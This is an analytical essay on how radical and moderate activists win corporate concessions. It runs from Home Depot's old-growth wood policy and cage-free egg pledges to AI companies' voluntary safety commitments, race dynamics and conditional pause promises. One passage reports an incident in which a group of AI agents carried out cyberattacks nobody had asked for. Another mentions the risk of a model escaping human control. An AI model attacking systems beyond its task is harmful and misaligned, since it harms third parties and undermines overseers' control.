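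The finding that offers rose with the threatened harm is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers excluded company players who lowered an offer when the harm rose. They reasoned that these players had probably misunderstood the game. They also describe the experiment as a way to calibrate the model, not to test it.

More surprisingly, players favored Adcom, which already had a basic privacy policy. 69% of PrivacyPlus players chose it, even though the offers they saw from the two companies were drawn at random from the same range. When Stryker players could set a separate budget for each campaign, they spent about $12 against Adcom and $21 against Tracker. A modest early concession may therefore earn a company gentler treatment from both radicals and moderates, and Adcom's players did offer the moderates slightly less than Tracker's players did.

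In the game, an endorsement protects a company completely, but real agreements give less protection. Walmart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005, which may have led some environmental campaigners to back off, but union-backed activists kept attacking its labor practices. More radical environmentalists may also ignore a deal others have made. If an agreement averted only half of a $30 harm, the most a company would give for it would fall from $50 to $35.

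### How earlier campaigns change a company

A company's willingness to concede may depend on earlier campaigns. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and counted boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues. Investors submit these proposals to a company's annual meeting, and the company can agree to them, let shareholders vote on them, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to exclude them.

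Those responses gave each company a receptivity score from −1 to 1. If a company received *V* proposals, agreed to *P* of them and tried to exclude a smaller number *N*, its score was

(*P*² − *PN*) / *V*²

A company that agreed to three of four proposals and tried to exclude the fourth would score (9 − 3) / 16, or about 0.38.

Each additional boycott or proposal raised the odds that a company would start publishing a social responsibility report the next year by about 16%, although that estimate is borderline. Each one also raised the odds of a new board committee on the subject by about 26%. McDonnell and colleagues then matched companies that made 121 such changes with similar companies that had not. Receptivity scores at the companies that made changes rose by 0.23 relative to the others, and a difference was still visible four years later. Most of it arose because the other companies'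 scores fell by about 0.15, while scores at the companies that made changes rose by less than 0.1. The reports and committees may therefore mainly have kept companies from becoming less receptive.

McDonnell and colleagues suggest that directors on such a committee pay more attention to social problems because others can blame them for scandals. Reports give outsiders information to use against the company, and King adds that companies often hire former activists to write these reports.

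The study does not separate radicals from moderates, so it cannot show that one helped the other. It does suggest that receptivity can result from earlier campaigns, so moderates who get a friendly hearing may owe it to campaigners who won nothing years before. Receptive companies also attract more demands than neutral ones. Companies with a positive score received an average of 0.63 social proposals a year, compared with 0.30 for neutral companies. The most resistant received 1.46, though they were also larger and more prominent. In a follow-up, *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists prefer targets at either extreme of receptivity.

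### Home Depot and old-growth wood

In the late 1990s, the home improvement chain Home Depot sold about a tenth of America's lumber, some of it from ancient forests. Gentler approaches had achieved little. According to Greenpeace (2010), environmental groups had persuaded the company in 1992 to promise to stop selling products that came from destroying such forests, but it still had not kept that promise.

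The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), whose tactics some other environmentalists scorned, led a coalition against Home Depot. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, protesters appeared at 75 stores on October 14, 1998. *Felling the Lumbering Giants* (Krill 2001), a RAN organizer's account, counts more than 600 demonstrations in all. Activists took over store intercoms to direct shoppers to old-growth products, and some local authorities refused permits for new stores. At a meeting with RAN, the head of Home Depot Canada, Annette Verschuren, said she had ignored the protests until an activist in a bear costume climbed into the rafters of the store next to her office. She then promised a commitment within months.

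Investors applied more conventional pressure. Trillium Asset Management and the As You Sow Foundation filed a shareholder proposal asking Home Depot to stop selling old-growth wood, and it won 11.8% of the votes in May 1999. The company resisted "arbitrary deadlines" because it feared losing business to rivals that still sold the wood. But on August 26, its chief executive, Arthur Blank, announced that Home Depot would stop selling wood from endangered areas by the end of 2002 and give preference to certified wood.

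A vote that small could not have forced the decision. But Michael Brune of RAN called the proposal "the final straw" in E Magazine's *Making Change, One Share at a Time*, so protesters and investors seem to have reinforced each other. This fits a positive radical flank effect imperfectly, because RAN negotiated with the company as well as disrupting it. Greenpeace also changed roles. It had hung a banner from a Home Depot store, but after the announcement it offered its forest experts to help carry out the policy.

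Home Depot soon had less reason to fear its rivals. Activists contacted its ten largest competitors, and within two months the biggest, Lowe's, promised a stronger and faster policy before anyone had demonstrated against the company. By early 2001, six more of the ten had made similar promises. Two large home builders gave in a week before planned protests against them.

Home Depot kept part of its promise. It had not finished the phase-out by 2003, but five years after the announcement, Trillium Asset Management's *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy* reported that the company could trace all its wood products, had cut purchases from Indonesia by more than 85%, and had brokered an agreement to protect native forests in Chile. RAN told the trade journal TTJ that progress was "impressive" but that the company had failed to lead the market away from old-growth wood.

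The meaning of "endangered" remained in dispute for years. Krill reported in 2001 that two other retailers were already claiming that a contested Canadian rainforest was not endangered. In 2022, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) complained in its critique *Home Depot* that the company still had not defined the term. That May, 64% of shareholder votes backed a proposal for stronger efforts against deforestation. The company issued stricter standards for high-risk regions in 2024, according to Green Century's *Home Depot Issues New Sustainable Forestry Report* (2024). NRDC objected that the standards left out North America.

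### Cage-free eggs

Since the 1990s, animal groups have asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that most of the companies' pledges to do so were made in 2015 or later, and that more than 1,000 were due in 2025. The companies that signed include the supermarket chain Kroger, the hotel group Marriott and the food manufacturers Unilever and Kraft Heinz.

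Groups use very different tactics to change the industry. Some help egg producers build cage-free supply. The Humane League negotiates pledges but also protests and publicly names companies that fall behind. More radical groups, such as Direct Action Everywhere, enter farms at night, remove animals and film the conditions. Compared with them, the Humane League is a moderate partner with a specific request. But because many companies faced several kinds of group at once, we cannot tell from the number of pledges how much the radicals contributed.

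By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier, according to the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that the Humane League founded. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* adds that 45.7% of American laying hens then lived outside cages. Campaigners are not solely responsible for that share, because about ten US states have passed cage-free laws. The 92% figure counts companies rather than eggs, and it includes a company once that company announces that it has finished. Most importantly, it excludes the large group of pledges due in 2025.

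That group has done worse in places. Kroger missed its deadline, as Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports, and faces a pressure campaign from another group, Animal Equality. Ten international companies that had promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 had not confirmed doing so in Asia by November 2026, according to a campaigners' press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026). Three of them published figures that show the gap:

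| Company | Europe or North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| IHG (hotels) | 99.2% of US hotels in line with the pledge | 0% in Greater China |
| Marriott | 90.8% of egg spending at managed US hotels | 59.1% in Greater China |
| Unilever | 100% of eggs | 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) |

Unilever has said it will drop its worldwide target, Kraft Heinz now limits its pledge to North America and Europe, and Sodexo, a catering company, has given itself until 2035 in some countries. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever in August 2025, but a year later the Humane League listed it among six brands abandoning their commitments.

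### Why these companies could concede

Neither campaign threatened a company's main business. Home Depot sold about $5 billion of wood products a year, at most around a sixth of its sales, and could replace the disputed wood with other wood. Hotels could serve the same breakfast with different eggs. Campaigners also quickly got rivals to agree to similar terms, so the companies that moved first were not at a disadvantage for long. Outsiders could check much of what companies had promised by tracing eggs to their suppliers and lumber to its place of origin.

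The differences between regions support this explanation. The same executives made one worldwide promise and kept it much better where cage-free eggs were plentiful. Kraft Heinz says it will monitor their "availability and affordability" elsewhere. But Western markets also have more cage-free laws and older campaigns, so cost may not be the only reason. Home Depot had a similar supply problem, because few North American loggers had certified wood to sell.

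### Should AI safety campaigns copy them?

Some advocates of a pause in AI development argue that the AI safety movement has relied too heavily on persuasion from the inside. They say AI companies have little reason to accept voluntary safety measures while the public is indifferent, but a company facing protests and public distrust might invite outside testers in to improve its image. In Baron and colleagues' model, distrust would raise *r*, the value of an endorsement, and protests would raise *h*. Others suggest starting with companies that lag on safety, so that each concession brings the industry closer to a common standard.

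People who work with AI companies worry that protesters will make the companies less cooperative toward everybody in the movement. Advocates reply that radical vegans have made it easier for more conventional animal groups to get meetings. This is their impression, and nobody has tested whether the same is true for AI.

A more serious objection to the comparison is the cost of complying. Home Depot could change the wood it sold and remain a hardware chain, but a frontier AI company that stopped training more capable models would give up the basis of its business. The comparison works better for smaller demands, such as outside testing or publishing safety plans. Even for these, campaigners could reach Home Depot's main competitors with letters and a credible threat of pickets, whereas some leading AI developers are in China, where Western protesters have little influence.

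A pledge on AI safety is also harder to check than a pledge on eggs. A company could pass an agreed test without making its models much safer, just as a retailer could satisfy a pledge about "endangered" forests by choosing a narrow definition of the word. Campaigners can partly avoid this problem by asking for actions that outsiders can observe, such as giving independent testers access to a model before its release.

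The long deadlines in these agreements may be the hardest part for AI safety campaigners to copy. Home Depot gave itself more than three years to meet its pledge, and many food companies gave themselves about ten. Campaigners could go back to companies that missed their deadlines because the forests and the hens would still need protection. A ten-year pledge from an AI company would be of little use to people who expect dangerous systems within a few years.

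## Telling a real concession from an empty one

Radical pressure hasn't helped moderates much if it only wins them a promise that a company can keep without changing anything. We therefore need to judge what the target actually conceded when we test for a radical flank effect.

### Gamson's four outcomes

William Gamson used two measures of success in his study of 53 American challenging groups. As Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, explains, the first was acceptance, meaning that a group's opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. The second was whether the people the group spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or in its aftermath. Together they give four outcomes:

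| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Group accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Group not accepted** | Preemption | Collapse |

Gamson uses "preemption" for cases where a target grants gains but refuses to recognize the group that demanded them. In the 1880s, for example, Otto von Bismarck's government gave German workers sickness and accident insurance while a law banned socialist meetings and newspapers. A preemptive concession to moderates is different because the target normally recognizes the moderates, so for them it is a full response. The same concession may be preemption for the radicals if their supporters benefit but officials still refuse to meet with the radicals.

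Gamson made little use of the four outcomes in his own analysis and mostly tested the two measures separately. He found that groups that used violence tended to succeed. The sociologist Jack Goldstone objected to Gamson's treatment of outcomes, among other things. He reanalyzed the data and found that neither tactics nor organization affected success.

Later researchers dropped or changed both measures. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) points out that a movement with far-reaching goals can fail to achieve its program and still win a great deal for its supporters. A government may also grant a one-time symbolic benefit, mainly to reassure voters. Acceptance is weak evidence of success in a democracy, because democratic governments generally recognize the organizations that challenge them.

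Amenta and colleagues recommend following a demand through four stages: agenda-setting, the law's content, its passage and its implementation. Protest has the most influence at the first stage, when officials can respond with a speech or a hearing. Moderates who benefit from someone else's protest may therefore get attention quickly but get much less help from it when officials write and enforce the rules.

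### Co-optation by targets and donors

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of co-optation in his 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots*. He defined it as bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to it. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted rural development. He called it formal co-optation when outsiders get seats and a share of the responsibility but no real power. In informal co-optation, the organization gives powerful outsiders real influence in return for their support. The TVA let agricultural colleges and their allies among established farmers run its farm program, and they turned the agency against some of its own conservation plans.

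Access can change the organization that grants it as well as the people who receive it. A seat on an AI company's advisory board counts here as co-optation if the company still makes the decisions it would have made anyway. The seat is worth more if board members can point to a decision they changed.

Donors can redirect a movement too. After 1930, the NAACP shifted its main effort from fighting lynching and mob violence to fighting segregated education. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis attributes this shift largely to the NAACP's biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service (the Garland Fund). She calls this "movement capture" because the fund used its money to change what the organization worked on.

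But the NAACP's new agenda also produced results. According to *The Radicals' Fund* (Witt, 2020), the Garland Fund helped start the litigation that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. The fund existed to support liberal and left-wing causes, so it was not a conservative donor taming a radical organization. Still, the ruling did not protect anyone from lynching, which Congress did not make a federal crime until 2022. Whether the new direction was a gain therefore depends on which of the NAACP's original aims one considers.

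### Settling with the "realists"

Activists often cite a 1991 speech by Ronald Duchin as proof that companies try to split movements. Duchin was a vice president of Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin, a Washington public relations firm that gathered information on activists for large companies. He was speaking to American cattle producers, and a trade magazine, *Calf News Cattle Feeder*, reported the speech. RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter hostile to the firm, printed long excerpts in *PR Firms for Hire to Undermine Democracy* (1993).

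Duchin sorted activists into radicals, opportunists, idealists and realists. In the quoted passages, he says that companies should educate idealists and negotiate with realists, who "can live with trade-offs." Radicals would then lose their credibility. Popular summaries say he advised companies to isolate the radicals, turn the idealists into realists and co-opt the realists, but "isolate" and "co-opt" are the newsletter's words. His most cynical advice was to give opportunists "at least the perception of a partial victory."

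The excerpts still support the main charge, since Duchin plainly wanted companies to use agreements with realists to weaken everybody else. He also warned that the voices of idealists and radicals would grow stronger if business stayed out of policymaking, which is close to a positive radical flank effect described from the company's side.

Carter's *Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin* traces the firm's method to a boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula in poor countries. After three years of confrontation, Nestlé hired Jack Mongoven, later one of the firm's founders. He and a colleague won some organizations over to the company's side and set up a commission, which included former boycotters, to monitor Nestlé's conduct. Carter considers the commission a way of defeating the boycott without answering the boycotters' concerns. She takes most of this history from two critics of the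 public relations industry, John Stauber and Sheldon Rampton. Whether the concession was real depends on whether the commission could make Nestlé change how it sold formula, not on who its members were.

Philip Morris's internal documents, released through lawsuits, are better evidence of such a strategy because the company wrote them for its own use. From 1995 it planned to work with "moderate" anti-smoking groups, preferably on laws against selling cigarettes to minors, and to portray the others as prohibitionists. It expected to benefit even if the moderates refused, since it could then question their motives. Research has found that restricting minors' access does little to reduce youth smoking, so a company could concede such a law to moderates without losing many sales.

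An empty concession and a valuable one may begin the same way, with the company inviting the moderates to talks while the radicals are still outside. We have to look at what the moderates got rather than at the company's motive, because a company that only wants to split its opponents may still have to give the moderates something valuable.

### A scale for concessions

Concessions can be graded by how easily the target can withdraw them and how easily outsiders can check them:

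| Grade | What the target does | What happens if it backs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement | Says that it shares the concern | Very little, because it promised nothing |
| 2. Access | Meets the moderates or gives them a seat | They lose their access |
| 3. Revocable promise | Says what it will do | Bad publicity, if anybody notices |
| 4. Verifiable practice | Acts in a way that outsiders can check | Outsiders can see the change and respond |
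| 5. Binding rule with penalties | Accepts a duty that it cannot cancel alone | Fines, lawsuits or loss of permission |

Home Depot's forest policy began as a promise and partly became a verifiable practice once the company could trace its wood. Some arrangements combine concessions of different grades. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. This arrangement grants only access unless its terms also let the evaluator publish its findings. Agreements such as the White House Accord of September 2026 also need to be graded clause by clause.

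The scale measures how firm a concession is, not how large. A law can be weak, as the Fair Housing Act was, and a company's voluntary practice may do more good than such a law would require. It also matters whether the target would have made the change anyway. A statement or a meeting is weak evidence that moderates gained unless it leads to something firmer, and a promise is evidence to the extent that the target keeps it.

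### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The other commitments covered rewards for finding flaws, watermarks, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Nobody set up a system to monitor whether the companies complied.

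Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside testers or had a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

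| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53%. The study's text lists Adobe at 37%, but only 50% fits its reported averages. Apple had less than six months between signing and the cutoff, while the others had more than 15 months.

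A low score may reflect secrecy as well as inaction, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company might reasonably keep its defenses secret, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points. The average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, since such a program works only if people know about it.

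The scores can also overstate how much companies did. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so the promise to watermark such content barely applied to them. They still got full marks for it, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

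Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The first seven signers scored 69% on average, and the next eight scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments suited how they already did business. If so, even a high score may be weak evidence that the promises changed anything.

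On the scale, the commitments as a whole were revocable promises, though some parts became verifiable practices at some companies, such as publishing the results of safety tests. The companies made these promises to a government, so we can use their record to judge how reliable such promises are, but not whether radicals helped moderates to get them.

### Seoul and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google, OpenAI and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In Commitment I, they promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate." In Commitment VIII, they promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment. The commitments were voluntary, and no country enforced them.

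Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of both the Seoul commitments and the company's earlier promises to the White House. Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. But by then Google had made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

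According to TIME, Google published a report 22 days after releasing the model, with only a brief section on safety tests. On April 28 it added a 17-page document that mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. PauseAI (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust." *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also reported the accusation. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and three testing organizations, which it named, but that the institute had received the model only after the release.

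The complaint about Google's silence is stronger than the one about the delay. Neither of the two commitments set a deadline for publishing a report, and PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* itself accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the first. Commitment VIII is clearer, and for months Google did not say whether any government had tested the model, even when journalists asked. Google's answer in August, five months after the public had begun using the model, supplied much of the missing explanation.

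Other companies were late too. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. The director of PauseAI's British branch said the group had focused on Google because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. He concluded that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation.

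The Seoul commitments still had some value. PauseAI's broader aim is radical, but here it was asking Google to keep a promise and to set a timetable for future safety reports. Parliamentarians could support those requests without supporting a halt to AI development. If Google had not signed the commitments, parliamentarians would first have had to argue that the company owed anyone an explanation.

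## Can AI companies concede while they are racing?

An AI company loses little by publishing a safety report on time, but it may lose a great deal by slowing down if its rivals don't. Race pressure therefore raises the concession cost by an amount that depends on what other companies do.

In the invented example used earlier, pressure from radicals left a target willing to make any concession that cost it less than 9. Suppose an AI company would lose 15 by restraining itself alone, but only 3 if its rivals did the same. If *p* is the chance that they match it, the expected cost of conceding is

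3*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 12*p*

This is below 9 only if *p* is greater than one half. If two companies are equally worried about AI and face the same protests, one may concede and the other refuse because only the first expects its rivals to follow.

Radicals affect how sure a company must be that its rivals will match a concession. With moderates alone the limit was 3, so even a company that was certain of being matched had no reason to concede. If more pressure raised the limit from 9 to 12, a chance of being matched of just over one in four would be enough. Pressure on the rivals also helps, because it makes them more likely to follow.

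The number of rivals also matters. If four rivals each independently have an 85% chance of following, the chance that all four follow is about 52%. With a fifth rival, the chance that all follow drops to about 44%, and the company refuses to concede.

### Why activists ask for conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if named others do the same. It removes the risk of losing 15 by acting alone, because the company does nothing until its rivals have agreed to join it. This is why activists who want AI development halted may ask a chief executive to promise to stop if rival companies do, rather than to stop immediately.

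Whether companies would keep such promises depends on what they could gain by breaking them. The table shows one company's total costs, including the 3 of pressure that remains after a deal:

| | Rivals restrain themselves | Rivals keep racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains itself** | 6 | 18 |
| **Company refuses** | 12 | 12 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company does best by doing what the others do. Without a believable way to stop together, they can keep racing even though every company would prefer to end the race.

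The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a company gains enough by racing ahead while its rivals hold back. With a gain of 8, a company that refused to hold back when its rivals did would lose 4 instead of 12, which is less than the 6 it would lose by joining them. Every company would then refuse regardless of what the others did, although they would all be better off holding back together. A conditional commitment would fail because each company would want to break it once the others had acted. Preventing that would take a penalty greater than 2, or inspections that caught cheating before the company gained from it.

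Executives who say they would slow down if everyone did are describing an assurance game. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post, quotes a skeptic known as antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, who describes something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Antra argues that the reward for defecting from a pause would be "insanely large" and that a ban on training new models would hold for three or four years at most, though antra gives no data for that estimate. Antra's stronger argument is that people can profit from a powerful AI model in secret, whereas weapons of mass destruction are of little use unless others know about them. If so, inspectors would have to check what companies train and use internally as well as what they release.

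### Which demands a company can grant alone

Some demands hardly depend on rivals at all. The usual order, from cheapest to most expensive, is roughly this:

| Demand | Main cost to the company | What rivals gain if they do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time and possible embarrassment | Very little |
| Outside testing | Access for outsiders, who may find problems | Little, unless the tests hold up a release |
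| Delayed release | Weeks or months of sales | Customers who will not wait |
| Slower training | Weaker future models | A technical lead that may last |
| Halt | The basis of its business | Most of the market |

The order is not fixed. A two-week pause in training may cost less than a six-month delay in releasing a finished model.

The competitive disadvantage of slower training may also be growing. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He gave this as a reason for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. But if each model speeds up work on the next, a company that slows down alone and falls a few months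 behind may find it harder to catch up.

Amodei's plan follows the order in the table. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but Amodei thought limits on the rate of progress needed coordination among companies and, eventually, governments.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic had once promised more than that. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

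Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

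An appendix contains commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its own models until it can.
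- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's conditional commitment to match careful competitors is of limited value to campaigners because it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful. A single careless or secretive company would release Anthropic from it.

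In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that it had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at a reasonable cost, but that the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. For example, the research organization RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Protest cannot make a company do something beyond its power, but a company that cannot build perfect defenses can still pause.

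That part of the decision concerned Anthropic's willingness to pause. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while reckless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen." It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too great a disadvantage. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, though it was no longer obliged to.

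In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. At the least, the episode shows that race pressure can undo a concession years after a company makes it, if nobody outside the company can enforce it.

### Clauses that allow weaker safeguards

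Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on their rivals. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk their models added beyond that of competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Microsoft and Amazon worded theirs vaguely.

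OpenAI has one of the clearest clauses, under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but this condition still allows OpenAI to lower them nearly to the level of the least careful company's.

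Such a clause allows a company to relax its safeguards when others are careless, whereas a conditional commitment obliges it to take care if others do the same. The clause also makes each company's promises less reassuring, since everybody knows that one defection may lead the rest to follow.

The companies argue that strict safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can know enough about a competitor's model to be sure of this. They also point out that the harms can add up. If one model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second model like it could double the risk. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

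Other companies also weakened their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares successive versions of Google DeepMind's framework. In the first version, the company "would" pause deployment or development in certain circumstances. In the next, its response "may involve" a pause, and later versions contain no such commitment. In April 2026, Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its critical risk threshold with one to develop the model "with mitigations."

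### China and the companies that refuse

Even if every American company agreed to slow down, they might still fear Chinese companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies hold over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

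The lead therefore limits how long American companies can delay. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei estimated that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is shorter than a year, American companies cannot delay that long without China's cooperation, and any time they use now is unavailable later. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of advanced AI. But a lead in computing power does not translate directly into months, so it is hard to say how long a delay is possible.

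The argument gives American companies a reason to limit how much they slow down, but it does not justify refusing to slow down at all. A company that takes it seriously should be willing to use some of the American lead to work on safety, as Anthropic promised to do when it has a lead of its own.

Some American companies would not join a coordinated slowdown anyway. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against the idea, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reported. If the other companies regard Meta as a close competitor, his opposition lowers the chance that all their rivals will slow down too. Suppliers such as Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train AI models, could also lose sales if companies trained less.

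### What OpenAI gave up alone

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that a leading company can restrain itself even if its rivals do not. In the summer, a group of its AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what is known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks while it secured its systems, including some of the training for its next model, Astra. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on August 28.

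Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI confirmed on August 18 that it was pausing some work. It was not matching a rival, since Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep going.

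OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026, and could do that work better as a private company. The delay matters even if campaigners did not win it, because a private company can pause without worrying about its share price. But Altman's explanation is hard to check, and companies postpone listings for many reasons.

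These decisions contradict the claim that no company can slow down alone, but they do not show that one could do so for long. OpenAI paused only part of its training, continued smaller-scale work, and said it would eventually release Astra. A model that attacks systems nobody asked it to attack is also a worse product, so taking time to fix the problem may have saved the company money. In the example's terms, these measures probably cost OpenAI far less than 15, and the incident had raised the cost of continuing as before.

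### A constraint or an excuse?

When an executive claims that the company cannot slow down alone, campaigners have to decide whether to believe it. If the executive is sincere, campaigners should put pressure on the company's rivals and on governments. If not, they should keep pressing the company itself.

A company's refusal to slow down does not by itself show that it is insincere, because in an assurance game a sincere company also refuses if it thinks its rivals will probably not follow. Its response to smaller demands is better evidence. A company that refuses to publish its test results or admit outside evaluators can hardly blame competition, since neither would put it far behind. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedded evaluators, which is some evidence that they are sincere.

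A company can safely promise to act under conditions that it expects never to occur, so campaigners can also ask whether it is helping to bring those conditions about. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, was unimpressed by the companies' statements. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for slowing or pausing development under some circumstances, but only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the companies specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and none offered to go first.

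Amodei partly answered this criticism in his essay, because embedded evaluators could check whether companies were keeping an agreement. Altman also accepted that pacing would have "significant costs" and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." His position is hard to reconcile with treating competition as a complete excuse.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a blunter test on the night of September 12, after the heads of four leading AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop." Regulatory capture here means using regulation to protect established companies from competition.

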